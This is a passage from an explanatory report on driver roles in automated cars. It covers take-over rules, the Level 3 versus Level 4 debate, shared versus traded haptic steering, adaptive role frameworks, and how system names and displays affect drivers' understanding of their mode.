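The last step of a take-over depends on what the car does once the commuter has control. The simplest rule is to return to manual driving. Under the original Regulation 157, switching off the Level 3 function must not lead automatically to another function that continuously steers the car or controls its speed. The car may still reduce its steering support gradually, so that the commuter gets used to steering again.

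The regulation determines what the car does, but not what people expect. Some drivers in the Gothenburg study thought that Level 2 would resume. For *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Kim (2024) surveyed drivers online about who performs the driving tasks after a person intervenes. For certain scenarios, no single understanding of the rule was dominant.

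People can reasonably expect different things after even a simple action. Suppose the commuter brakes while her Level 2 function is on. She may think she has switched everything off, that she has taken over the speed while the car keeps steering, or that the automation will resume when she lifts her foot. A designer could sensibly make the system work in any of these ways.

No single rule matches what most drivers expect, so any rule will surprise many people the first time. People answering a survey at home may also expect something different from what they would expect at the wheel, where they can feel whether the car is steering. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that their own rule will be obvious to drivers.

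If the car moved from Level 3 to Level 2, a slow start by the commuter would do less harm, because the car would keep its lane and distance while she finished working out the traffic. But she would then be supervising when she knew least about her surroundings, and the smooth steering might lead her to think she still had nothing to do. If she had to take over the driving a few seconds later anyway, she would also have two role changes to follow instead of one.

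Always returning to manual driving gives the commuter one simple rule. It seems the better choice, provided the car fades out its steering support gradually. The drawback is greatest in urgent take-overs, when she must do all the driving with an incomplete picture of the traffic. Keeping automatic emergency braking on reduces the danger without giving her another role.

### The dispute over Level 3

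Bryant Walker Smith, the South Carolina law professor who estimated that a take-over needs at least six seconds, thinks it may make more sense for the industry to go straight to Level 4, Ta Nea reports. He compares the distance the car covers during a handover to the length of a football field. A car travelling at about 55 km/h covers an American football field, about 91 metres, in six seconds. At 120 km/h, it covers more than two fields in that time.

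A commuter with a Level 4 motorway function would still have to take over when she left the motorway. But all her take-overs would in effect be planned, because the car would have to reach safety by itself whenever she did not respond, and she would never have to take over because of a sudden fault. This is the main advantage of Level 4 over Level 3 for the person in the driver's seat.

Others doubt that Level 3 is worth the money. Paul Thomas, president of Bosch's North American business, said at the CES trade show that nobody knows whether it will ever make economic sense. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 find that it isn't worth the trouble. Both men are judging cost and convenience, and a system could be poor value even if every take-over went perfectly.

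The manufacturers pressing ahead argue that limited eyes-off driving is useful long before a car can drive everywhere. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, said the company can start saving its customers time immediately and affordably. Honda is also developing Level 3 for its 0 Series electric cars and plans mass production after 2027. Their case is strongest in slow traffic. There, the car can wait for the commuter to take over and still stop within a short distance, and stopping in its own lane puts her in less danger. But a system that works only in slow traffic also saves her the least time.

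If manufacturers skipped Level 3 and needed another decade to build Level 4, drivers would spend that decade supervising Level 2 systems at motorway speeds, and many of them supervise badly. The commuter has less to do with a Level 3 function that can stop the car safely when nobody responds than with a hands-free Level 2 function that she must watch throughout. Walker Smith's objection is much stronger against a Level 3 function that depends on her responding in time.

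General Motors intends its eyes-off system for mapped highways. At 120 km/h, a car travels almost half a kilometre if it waits 10 seconds for the driver to take over and then stops gently. To make Level 3 safe there, GM's engineers would need a car that can drive safely without the driver's help over that distance, and preferably leave the lane before it stops, which is most of what Level 4 requires on the same road.

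## The collaborator's role: sharing control instead of trading it

Each take-over in the commuter's car includes a moment when the system stops steering and she has to start. That moment would disappear if she and the system both steered all the time. Sheridan and Verplank, who devised the original levels of automation in 1978, called it trading control when a person and a computer work on the same task at different times, and sharing control when they work on it at the same time.

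Hands-free Level 2 driving is traded control, because the car does all the steering until the commuter intervenes. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) limits the term "shared control" to cases where the driver and the automation act together on a task that either could, in the right conditions, perform alone. It objects that researchers often use the term for any automation that still needs a person. A lane-departure warning is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

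A driver who shares control is a collaborator. Collaborating requires no better technology than supervising. In both cases the software works out where the car should go, and the designers choose whether the car steers there by itself or only nudges the steering wheel that way. They can also combine the two. For example, a driver who uses a nudging steering wheel with adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering but trades control of the speed.

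### How two parties turn one wheel

Haptic shared control works through the sense of touch. For steering, it repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Cameras locate the lane, and software calculates the path that the car should follow.
2. A motor applies a torque, or twisting force, that pulls the steering wheel towards that path.
3. The driver feels the pull and follows it, adds to it or resists it.
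4. The two torques add up, and the sum turns the wheel.
5. The software compares the car's new position with the path and adjusts the motor.

In its simplest form, the sum is

*torque on the wheel* = *driver's torque* + *system's torque*

As an invented example, suppose a gentle left-hand bend requires 3 newton metres of steering torque, about what a 1.6-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of the wheel would produce. The system applies 2 newton metres to the left. Torques to the left count as positive.

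| What the driver does | Driver | System | Sum | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the pull | +1 | +2 | +3 | Follows the bend |
| Lets go | 0 | +2 | +2 | Drifts towards the outside of the bend |
| Steers straight on, into an exit | −2 | +2 | 0 | Goes straight |
| Swerves right | −4 | +2 | −2 | Turns right |

In the last two cases, she has to cancel the system's pull before her own steering has any effect. A real system would probably also pull harder as the car left its path.

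Under traded control, the driver and the automation take turns steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a version in which the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. It gradually resumed once she had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. A driver in this car needs only 2 newton metres to swerve right, instead of 4. But if she relaxes her hands for a little over a second in the middle of a correction, the automation starts steering again.

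The main design decision in haptic steering is how hard the system pulls. A strong pull corrects more of the driver's mistakes but makes the system's mistakes harder for her to correct. Petermeijer contrasts continuous guidance with feedback that starts only when the driver exceeds a tolerance limit and so leaves her alone most of the time. The strength can also vary. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator experiment with a system that estimated grip from the electrical activity of the driver's forearm muscles. When the guidance weakened as drivers gripped harder, they steered with less effort.

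### Lane keeping and recovery from failure

In routine driving, haptic steering is only slightly better than manual steering. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues in which drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering manually and 7.4 with haptic guidance. In a 2015 study on a wider road, the average was 23 centimetres with manual steering and 14 or 16 with haptic guidance, depending on the type. The evidence for a haptic accelerator pedal is less clear. De Winter and colleagues list one such pedal among the modest successes, but in their figures the time gap to the car ahead varied more with the pedal (0.23) than without it (0.20).

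Automation alone can stay closer to the lane centre than people do, so better lane keeping is no reason to keep a person steering. The case for sharing control depends on what happens when the automation fails. In an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), it failed without warning just before a curve. All the drivers who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while those who had shared control stayed in their lane. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare. The experiment therefore can't show how many crashes sharing control would prevent, but it does show the advantage of already steering when the automation fails.

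An experiment on emergency steering favours traded control. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that steered around a pedestrian, either by itself or together with the driver, and sometimes made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter used their results to calculate how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the rest. There would be 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared control did worse because it still depended on the driver to steer correctly.

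De Winter adds that the automation would still do better even if it steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies. For strong guidance, his figures imply that drivers crashed at least 86 per cent of the time when the car steered the wrong way, so they could rarely overpower it. His calculation also assumes an emergency, so it leaves out the harm a car might do by swerving when there was none.

Abbink, who argues for sharing control, wants to exclude such emergency systems from the comparison because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter calls this a debating trick. J3016 similarly does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation. A car can have both haptic steering for normal driving and automatic braking for emergencies.

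Few researchers have compared sharing and trading directly. Petermeijer and colleagues did so on a test track in 2022, using the same software in both conditions to guide the car close past a parked one. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off when they took over. Under shared control, they could correct the path without switching it off, and they preferred this even though they felt the wheel push back. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) found that sharing was safer and more acceptable to drivers during overtaking than a conventional Level 2 system.

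Sharing might also help the commuter at the end of a traffic jam. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control*, note that studies of take-overs usually return the steering all at once to the driver, who then needs time to steady the car. They explored haptic shared control as a transition instead. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021) describes a simulator comparison at Delft University of Technology and the simulator company Cruden, and reports that this approach improved safety and driver performance. The guidance still needs adapting to the urgency of the take-over and the driver's intentions.

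### Attention and reliance

Abbink expects drivers who keep steering to stay attentive. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it. He warns that after long use a driver may be "physically engaged (hands-on) but mentally distracted (mind-off)". The test-track drivers who crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle make his warning credible, although they were supervising the car rather than steering it.

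Some drivers do simply follow the guidance. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, while attentive and while distracted. Guidance that adapted to their muscle activity reduced their workload and their risk of leaving the lane, compared with both manual steering and guidance of fixed strength. But with the fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow it, and a driver who does this regularly is close to being a supervisor again.

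Guidance can also encourage people to drive faster. In Melman's study, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with haptic steering and 105.7 km/h without it. The researchers prevented the increase by gradually weakening the guidance above a threshold speed, so designers can correct at least this form of reliance. Research on how people learn movements suggests that physical guidance can also hinder learning, but nobody has shown whether drivers lose more skill by sharing control or by trading it.

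### When driver and system disagree

*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), which uses a simulated driver, distinguishes two kinds of steering conflict. The driver and the system may plan different manoeuvres, such as when the driver wants to overtake while the system is keeping the car in its lane, or they may plan the same manoeuvre along different paths.

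George and colleagues studied conflicts in a simulator with 24 drivers to find out how far they felt in control of the car and responsible for it. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and steered past slower vehicles on a two-way rural road while the car held its speed at 50 km/h. Each completed one manual trial, then four with shared control and four with traded control in random order. In all eight automated trials, the car failed to detect a motorcycle and steered towards it without warning.

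The more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. They felt less in control when the wheel resisted them and more in control when subtle guidance matched what they wanted to do. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The drivers were all between 23 and 36, knew that the automation might fail and experienced a failure in every automated trial, so the experiment can't show whether either arrangement keeps people alert on a long, uneventful drive.

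Conflicts can also arise because driver and car perceive the road differently. In *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) looked for hazards caused by dividing the driving between a person and a machine. The car industry's usual method for rating hazards gives credit for the driver's ability to control the situation, assuming she is driving and aware of her surroundings. Monkhouse and colleagues instead asked who performs each part of the task, who monitors it and who could notice danger and act in time.

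One of their examples is a car that cuts in from the next lane. A driver who notices it starting to move over can slow down early. Adaptive cruise control does not react until the other car is well into the lane, and by then the system may need to brake harder than its design allows. In another example, packed snow blocks the radar, and the driver has to realise that the system can no longer detect other cars.

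The analysis also showed that a standard list of driving tasks leaves out using the automation appropriately and monitoring it. Both appear in the AgeLab list of supervision tasks, and sharing control does not remove them. If the commuter feels the wheel pull left, she still has to judge whether the car has detected something she missed or has misread the road. Monkhouse and colleagues tried their model on only three driver-assistance functions and have not yet developed a method for applying it.

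Authority can also be unclear. Some drivers in the San Francisco trial felt they were competing with a Level 2 car for control. Abbink replies that drivers can correct haptic guidance without switching it off, and that the system can learn from their corrections and adjust its path. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes a controller that yields when the driver steers firmly enough, though it was tested only in simulation.

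De Winter argues that no system can predict people's intentions perfectly, so some conflicts between driver and system will remain. In a 2017 study of cars on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping was uncomfortable. Drivers who switch it off get no benefit from it. Letting the driver override the system in every conflict would make it clear who has authority, but it would remove the protection that strong guidance offers when the driver steers the wrong way in an emergency.

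### Changing the role during the trip

Petermeijer suggests, as a hypothesis, that the best arrangement depends on the road. Trading control would suit simple environments where the car can request a take-over well in advance, while sharing would suit places where nobody can predict when the automation will fail. In busy city centres, the driver should steer alone. A car that followed this scheme would have to change the commuter's role several times on her way to work.

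Three frameworks would also adapt the role to the driver's condition. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian roles, *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) presents the driver-environment-vehicle (DEV) framework, and *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen, 2025) presents the Driver/Automation Fitness Plane.

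| Framework | What the car senses | What it decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian | Driver's attention, fatigue and grip; traffic, weather and collision risk | Whether to inform, assist or take over in an emergency | Proposed after a literature review, with use cases for e-scooters |
| DEV | Driver's state; complexity of the surroundings; automation available | Which automation features to switch on or off | Proposed only |
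| Fitness Plane | Driver's alertness and attention; state of the automation; road and traffic | Who drives, and whether to restore the driver's alertness | Conceptual, though researchers have tested parts of it |

Huang and colleagues define roles for the automation, and these determine the person's role. With the Advisor, the commuter drives and gets information, such as a warning of a sharp curve. The Co-Pilot adds steering torque or slows the car if she seems distracted, and she can override it at any time. The Guardian takes full control when a crash is imminent, for example when it calculates a collision risk above 95 per cent, and it can override her. The car's estimate of the risk therefore determines who has the final say. If the car mistook a plastic bag for a child, she could overrule it if it estimated the risk at 94 per cent, but not at 96.

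Halin and colleagues put numbers on the driver's and the car's abilities. The driver involvement deficit, *DID*, is 0 if she is fully able to drive and 1 if she cannot contribute at all. The vehicle engagement deficit, *VED*, is 0 for full automation and 1 for none. For surroundings of a given complexity, the cumulative deficit is

*CD* = *VED* + *DID* − 1

A negative result means that the driver and car together have more than enough resources for the task. If the result is positive, they have too few, and the car should act before that happens, for instance by stopping safely. With a vehicle deficit of 0.5 and a driver deficit of 0.2, the result is −0.3. If the driver becomes so drowsy that her deficit rises to 0.7, the result becomes +0.2.

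Halin and colleagues acknowledge that the sum assumes perfect cooperation. It also assumes that the driver's and the car's abilities never overlap. A driver and a car that both tend to miss motorcycles at night could have a negative cumulative deficit and still hit one. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the indexes.

The same researchers took a first empirical step in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), in which 29 people drove a simulated route six times, in three levels of traffic, with and without mental arithmetic. Participants used adaptive cruise control less in complex traffic, but the arithmetic made no significant difference. Drivers may therefore adjust their use of automation to the road but not to their own distraction, which would be a reason for the car to make that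 second adjustment for them. However, a sample this small could have missed a modest effect, and the study did not test the DEV framework.

Van Nes and colleagues plot the driver's fitness on one axis and the automation's on the other. If both are fit, the driver can choose who drives, or they can share control. If only one is fit, that one drives. If neither is, the car should stop safely. A "mediator" system would assess both and intervene early, perhaps by giving a bored driver something to do. The idea comes from a European research project that ran from 2019 to 2023, and van Nes and colleagues say it still needs extensive development and validation.

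Halin and colleagues warn that when the automation takes over from an unfit driver, she can become less fit because she has even less reason to pay attention. Taking over could also encourage misuse. In one of van Nes and colleagues' examples, a phone message distracts the driver and the automation takes over or offers to. A commuter in such a car would soon learn that she can get it to drive by picking up her phone.

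### Losing track of a changing role

Haptic steering can itself cause mode confusion. A driver who follows the system's path closely feels almost no force, so she can't tell by touch whether the guidance is on. De Winter points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he counts as haptic shared control, needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings. Pilot Assist was the Level 2 function in the Gothenburg study, where some drivers let go of the wheel. But missing a mode change does less harm if the driver is really sharing the steering.

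Automatic role changes are riskier, because the driver may have done nothing that would alert her to them. Halin and colleagues want many small adjustments, so that drivers can adapt gradually. But if a car can switch five features on and off independently, there are 32 possible combinations and 992 ways to mistake one for another. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but no driver could learn all the combinations.

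Van Nes and colleagues group the combinations into three modes. In the first, the driver is always responsible for driving; in the second, she stands by to take over within seconds; and in the third, she has time to sleep. Features can then change within a mode without changing her responsibility. Van Nes and colleagues still expect confusion in the first mode, where the available assistance may change often and suddenly.

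## Telling the driver which role applies: names, displays and fewer modes

A car that changes the commuter's role has to let her know which role she now has. Manufacturers influence what she believes about her role before she ever drives the car, because she learns the name of a function from an advertisement or a salesperson.

### What names suggest

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about the names of five Level 2 systems. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. Each driver judged two names, so about 800 people judged each one.

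Teoh (2020) reports in *What's in a name?* that drivers were most likely to consider each activity in the survey safe when the system was called Autopilot. Responses to the other four names differed less. According to the Swiss retailer Digitec, almost half of the respondents would take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 20 per cent with Traffic Jam Assist. The name alone may not explain this gap, because respondents may also have heard about Tesla's cars in the news.

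*What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017) found in an online survey that people expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in their names. "Assist" left people unsure whether the system assists the driver or the driver assists the system. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harms and colleagues (2021) compared such names with ones containing "auto" or "automatic", and found that the "auto" names made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. "Assist" is therefore safer, though not very clear. "Assisted driving", which did better than "driver assistance" in the AgeLab survey, may be clearer because it implies that the driver receives the help.

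Accurate information can also give the wrong impression. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* describes an experiment in which 90 people learned about a real system under an invented name, from a brochure, a video or a demonstration. Some learned about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on what it could do, and others about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits. Neither version included false information or left out anything critical to safety. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

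The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment on small differences in marketing and training materials. According to the driver-safety company eDriving, information that stressed convenience and capability and played down limits could inflate people's expectations of a system.

TecnoAndroid reports that China will ban misleading names from 2027, but a ban does not give drivers a common vocabulary. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* examined owner's manuals for Level 2 systems, including those of Tesla, Ford and BMW, and found brand names instead of the SAE levels. Some companies also promote "L2+" systems, although drivers have the same duty to supervise them as any other Level 2 system. If the commuter switches to another make of car, she has to learn new names for the same roles.

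### Three roles for the public

Germany's federal road research institute, BASt, has tried to create a vocabulary that works for every make of car. Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* describes the concept, which gives the person one role for each kind of driving: driver in assisted driving (Levels 1 and 2), user in automated driving (Level 3) and passenger in autonomous driving (Levels 4 and 5). The roles are compatible with J3016, but BASt stresses that the driver in assisted driving has to supervise the system and correct it immediately when necessary.

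The concept also includes instructions for a take-over. The user should look around and understand the traffic situation before switching the system off. After that, she is always the driver again.

Shi wants campaigns to explain how to use a system and dwell less on how people misuse it. She bases this on research into social norms, which suggests that people copy what they believe others do. Reporting that many drivers treat their cars as self-driving might therefore encourage more of them to do so. She cites a review which found that drivers who think their peers use phones at the wheel are more likely to do it themselves. This is weak support, because drivers who use their phones may be more inclined to think that everybody does. Shi did not test whether BASt's wording changes anyone's behaviour, although the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP and the German motoring club ADAC already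 use the concept.

Three roles are few enough to learn, but BASt uses "driver" both for someone who steers and for someone who supervises a hands-free system, so the word "assisted" has to convey a large change in the driver's job.

### Showing reliability or showing the task

Once the car is moving, its display has to show the driver's role. Suppose the commuter glances down while Level 2 is on. The display could show how reliable the automation is at that moment, perhaps with a confident or worried face, and leave her to infer that she should watch the road. Or it could show her task and which activities she is allowed, for instance with an open eye and a crossed-out phone.

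Researchers at SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, compared the two approaches in *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (Tinga, Cleij and colleagues, 2022). They showed people simulated drives over Microsoft Teams while an experimenter guided the session. Participants saw either the automation's reliability or the driver's task. Some displays also gave advance information, such as the time left until a mode change, the next mode and the reason for the change. Participants thought aloud during the drives and described their experience and preferences afterwards.

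Reliability information and advance information, especially together, gave the best results for understanding and usability. Advance information helped people understand upcoming changes without overloading them or making them rely too much on the system. The task display is directly relevant to roles, however, because it gave people a clearer understanding of which activities were permitted, as Czupi and Shi (2025) point out in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*.

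The better overall result for reliability does not show that it is the right information to display in a car with both Level 2 and Level 3. On a clear motorway, a good Level 2 system might steer reliably for an hour, so an accurate display could show a confident face for the whole hour, even though the commuter would still have to watch the road. In the Level 3 mode she might see the same face and be free to read. The two modes differ in what she has to do, and she could not infer that from reliability unless she already knew the rule that the display is supposed to help her with.

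The two kinds of information also overlap, since an instruction to monitor the road implies that the automation may fail. Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, cite work by van den Beukel and by Yang in favour of showing the driver's task, while Czupi and Shi cite apparently the same work in favour of showing reliability. A sensible display would always show the task and give the automation's reliability as the reason for it.

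### A display for four modes

Tinga and van Zeumeren's group developed its display for the European project that also produced the Fitness Plane. They began with a literature review and five studies of 68, 24, 29, 16 and 9 people, 146 in all. The studies used interviews, questionnaires and thinking aloud, and none was an on-road test. The studies led to eight requirements at three levels of importance.

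| Importance | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Must | Show the current mode continuously |
| Must | Show the time left in the mode, or until the next one, continuously |
| Must | Be intuitive and easy to understand |
| Must | Avoid overloading the driver with information |
| Should | Show the next mode when a change is close |
| Should | Nudge the driver towards what she should do |
| Should | Show the modes expected along the route if she asks |
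| May | Guide a first-time user through the display before offering automation |

The sixth requirement is a compromise in the dispute over reliability and tasks. In the five studies, explicitly telling drivers that they could now work on a laptop, for example, seemed too direct. Tinga and colleagues therefore wanted to arrange the car so that the right activity was the easiest to choose.

In the second phase, two designers and three human-factors experts worked on the display for about a year, with advice from around 20 project partners. Their first version distinguished four modes.

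| Mode | Label | Colour | Apps available | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual driving | White | Calls, music, navigation | Normal position |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Assisted driving | Amber | Calls, music, navigation | Normal position |
| Level 3, on standby | Piloted driving | Purple | Also social media, internet, email | Normal position |
| Level 4, time to sleep | Piloted driving | Dimmed purple | Also social media, internet, email | Moves away from the driver |

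The colour appeared on light strips, on the displays and as a glow from the doors and dashboard. Greying out email in assisted driving is a typical nudge, because it discourages the commuter from reading without telling her not to, though it doesn't affect her phone.

The shared label for the last two modes is a more serious weakness. Tinga and colleagues expected a person to want the most comfortable mode available, so they let the car switch from standby to time-to-sleep by itself and used one name to keep the choice simple. But "piloted driving" then covers both a role in which the commuter may sleep and one in which she has to be ready to take over.

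### What the evaluation found

In the third phase, 18 people looked at the display in virtual reality, in six rounds of three. They saw each mode for three minutes, in an order that hid any progression from less to more automation, and nobody explained the symbols. After each round, the designers changed what had caused trouble.

| Measure | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the team identified | 13 | 6 |
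| Participants' comprehension, as the team rated it (1 to 10) | 5.97 | 8.42 |
| Participants' rating of how well the display helped them understand (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.92 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.67 | 78.33 |
| Task load (0 to 100) | 17.08 | 18.33 |

The largest improvements are in the team's own ratings, and the team included the lead designer, who had a reason to see progress. Participants' ratings of their understanding hardly changed. Usability rose by 11.7 points, but with three people in each round, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Tinga and colleagues ran no significance tests because there were so few participants. The method is good at finding faults in a design but much less suited to proving that the finished design works.

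People did not realise that two light strips belonged together, so the designers removed one. They were also puzzled when the symbols for adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping went dark in the more automated modes, since the car was still doing both. A symbol of one hand on the wheel, meant to suggest readiness in Level 3, made people think they had to keep holding the wheel. To make mode changes more noticeable, the designers added a 20-second sequence in which a voice named the new mode and its symbol appeared on the windscreen, and then the other displays lit up one by one.

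Six problems remained at the end:

- Some people did not notice the steering wheel moving away.
- Some still took the hand symbol literally.
- People unfamiliar with the systems did not understand the abbreviations "ACC" and "LKA".
- Some overlooked the mode symbols, even after the designers had enlarged them.
- Some missed or misunderstood the different lengths of the light strip.
- Some connected the countdown with navigation, for instance with an approaching turn.

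Tinga and colleagues expect instruction, experience or a physical car to solve most of these. That is plausible for the steering wheel, because a driver in a real car would find its movement hard to miss. But the wheel and the strip's length were also two of the cues that separated standby from time-to-sleep, which shared a label. Tinga and colleagues report that participants did understand the difference in responsibilities, so the remaining cues may have been enough. However, the participants were alert when they described the display, so their answers may not reflect what a driver would understand on waking from a nap.

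### Names and reminders together

BASt tested a more direct approach in March 2023, when Czupi and Shi showed 37 of its employees, none from the automotive engineering division, short videos of displays for seven driving automation systems. Nineteen saw "informative" displays with descriptive names and a brief reminder of the driver's duties. The other 18 saw the same symbols and colours with marketing-style names and no reminders.

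| System | Marketing-style name | Descriptive name | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Intelligent Cruise | Adaptive Cruise Control | Steer and stay ready to brake |
| Level 2 | Premium Cruise | Assisted Mode | Supervise and correct |
| Level 2, hands-free | Pilot Cruise | Assisted Mode hands-off | Supervise and correct |
| Level 3 | Ultimate Pilot | Automated Mode | You may disengage, but remain available for take-over |
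| Level 4 | AI Drive | Autonomous Mode | You may fully disengage from traffic |

The two remaining systems involved remote operation and had no reminders. The descriptive names and reminders were in German, and the marketing-style names in English, as is common in German car advertising. After each video, participants answered questions about their role and what they were allowed to do.

| Result | Informative displays | Marketing-style names |
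|---|---|---|
| Correct about their role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct about who performs the driving task | 68% | 53% |
| Correct about how they could behave | 68% | 51% |
| Correct about which of six activities were allowed | 53% | 44% |
| Put all the names in order of automation | 6 of 19 people | 0 of 18 people |
| Put all the symbols in order of automation | 15 of 19 people | 8 of 18 people |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for permitted activities (*p* = 0.19). That exception weakens the case for the reminders, because people who can name their role as "the user" may still not know what it allows them to do in practice, such as watching a film or taking a nap, which were both among the activities included.

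The informative displays helped especially with hands-free Level 2. Czupi and Shi suggest that people need the reminder more in this mode because they find it odd to be responsible for driving with their hands off the wheel. Understanding of Level 4 was relatively low in both groups. This may be partly because the names "automated" and "autonomous" are easy to mix up, although only one of the two modes permits sleep.

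Both groups had read BASt's explanation of the three roles before they saw any video. People therefore scored only 50 per cent soon after an explanation when the names on the display didn't help them. The informative group still got more than a quarter of the answers about their role wrong. Czupi and Shi changed the names and the reminders together, so it is unclear which helped more, although over half of the informative group reported relying on the reminders.

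The experiment was a preliminary test of whether the displays were informative, and participants sat at a computer. It shows that role-based wording can improve answers to questions about roles, but in the earlier driving studies, some people answered correctly and still took their hands off the wheel.

### Light, sound and touch

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* covers 103 papers, 42 of them on automated driving. Most designs use words on a display, often with symbols, but there is no common terminology for the modes. A driver who is watching the road, as she should in Level 2, does not see a reminder on the instrument panel, so researchers have added lights, sounds, vibration in the seat or wheel, slight tilting of the car and even scent.

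Coloured light, sound and vibration each have drawbacks. Coloured light can stay on throughout a mode without the driver having to read anything, and in the virtual-reality test other parts of the display still conveyed the mode to people who had missed its symbol. But colours can mean different things in different cultures. Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking, but it ends, so it is better for marking a change than for showing a lasting state. In one study in the review, a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel did not communicate the mode well enough. Vibration lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, but people can find it imprecise and annoying, and in another study vibration in the steering wheel made drivers respond worse.

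The review found that existing displays are too crude to represent every mode, but that it is hard to add cues without overloading people. It suggests that a car could predict when a driver will be confused and show extra information only then. But the car would have to estimate what the driver believes, which researchers can barely measure even in an experiment.

Advance notice has better support. It helped in SWOV's online experiment, and Tinga and colleagues' final design combined several forms of it. As a change approached, a strip of light on the steering wheel shrank and pulsed, a gentle sound played, and a countdown pulsed in time with the strip. Participants understood that they had to pay attention as the countdown neared zero, although some misunderstood why.

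The car can give advance notice only of changes it can predict. The Level 3 mode can count down to the end of its permitted stretch of motorway, but a lane-keeping function cannot predict when low sun will make it lose the markings. Tinga and colleagues also showed the countdown in their assisted mode, although they define it as one in which the technology can stop working at any moment. The commuter could reasonably take "12 minutes" there as a promise. SWOV found no overreliance on advance information in its online drives, but the participants were not in danger and did not have months to get used to a countdown that was nearly always right.

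### Changing the modes themselves

These displays help the driver keep track of the modes, but engineers can also change the modes so that she has less to track.

The most obvious way to reduce mode confusion is to offer fewer modes. Feldhütter's comparison found that drivers made more mode errors when Level 2 and Level 3 alternated than with Level 2 alone, which is more direct evidence for this approach than any display study offers. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* mentions fewer modes only as one suggestion for making displays easier to use. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* recommends a small number of clearly distinct modes for the public, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. This advice is based on a workshop with seven experts and a reading of documents rather than tests with drivers.

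Reducing the number of modes must reduce the number of roles, not just the number of names. "Piloted driving" cut the labels from four to three but left the commuter with four sets of duties. Removing a mode would also give her more to do. Without Level 2 she would steer on the open motorway every day, and without Level 3 she would have to supervise in every jam. Which loss is worse depends on how well she supervises, so a manufacturer cannot decide which mode to remove by counting modes.

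If two modes stay in the same car, designers can make them feel different. The San Francisco trial did this with a steering wheel that locked, and most drivers knew when they had to pay attention, though the trial had no comparison group with an ordinary wheel. Tinga and colleagues' designs follow the same idea with a retracting wheel and a gear selector that shows the mode by its position as well as its colour and lettering. Such a selector helps only if it moves when the car changes mode by itself. Otherwise it would show the commuter the mode she last chose instead of the one she is in.

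A consistent rule after every take-over is simpler to provide than any of these. In BASt's concept, the user always becomes the driver again. The Gothenburg car followed the same rule, and confusion after a take-over had disappeared by the second request, so drivers seem to learn the rule easily but not to guess it. A car could state the rule when it asks the driver to take over. In BASt's informative displays, the Level 3 take-over request included the words "Please drive yourself!", and all 19 people who saw it understood it, compared with 17 of the 18 who saw the request without words. The difference is negligible, but the question was about the request itself. Czupi and Shi did not examine whether the message would also stop a driver from expecting Level 2 to resume.

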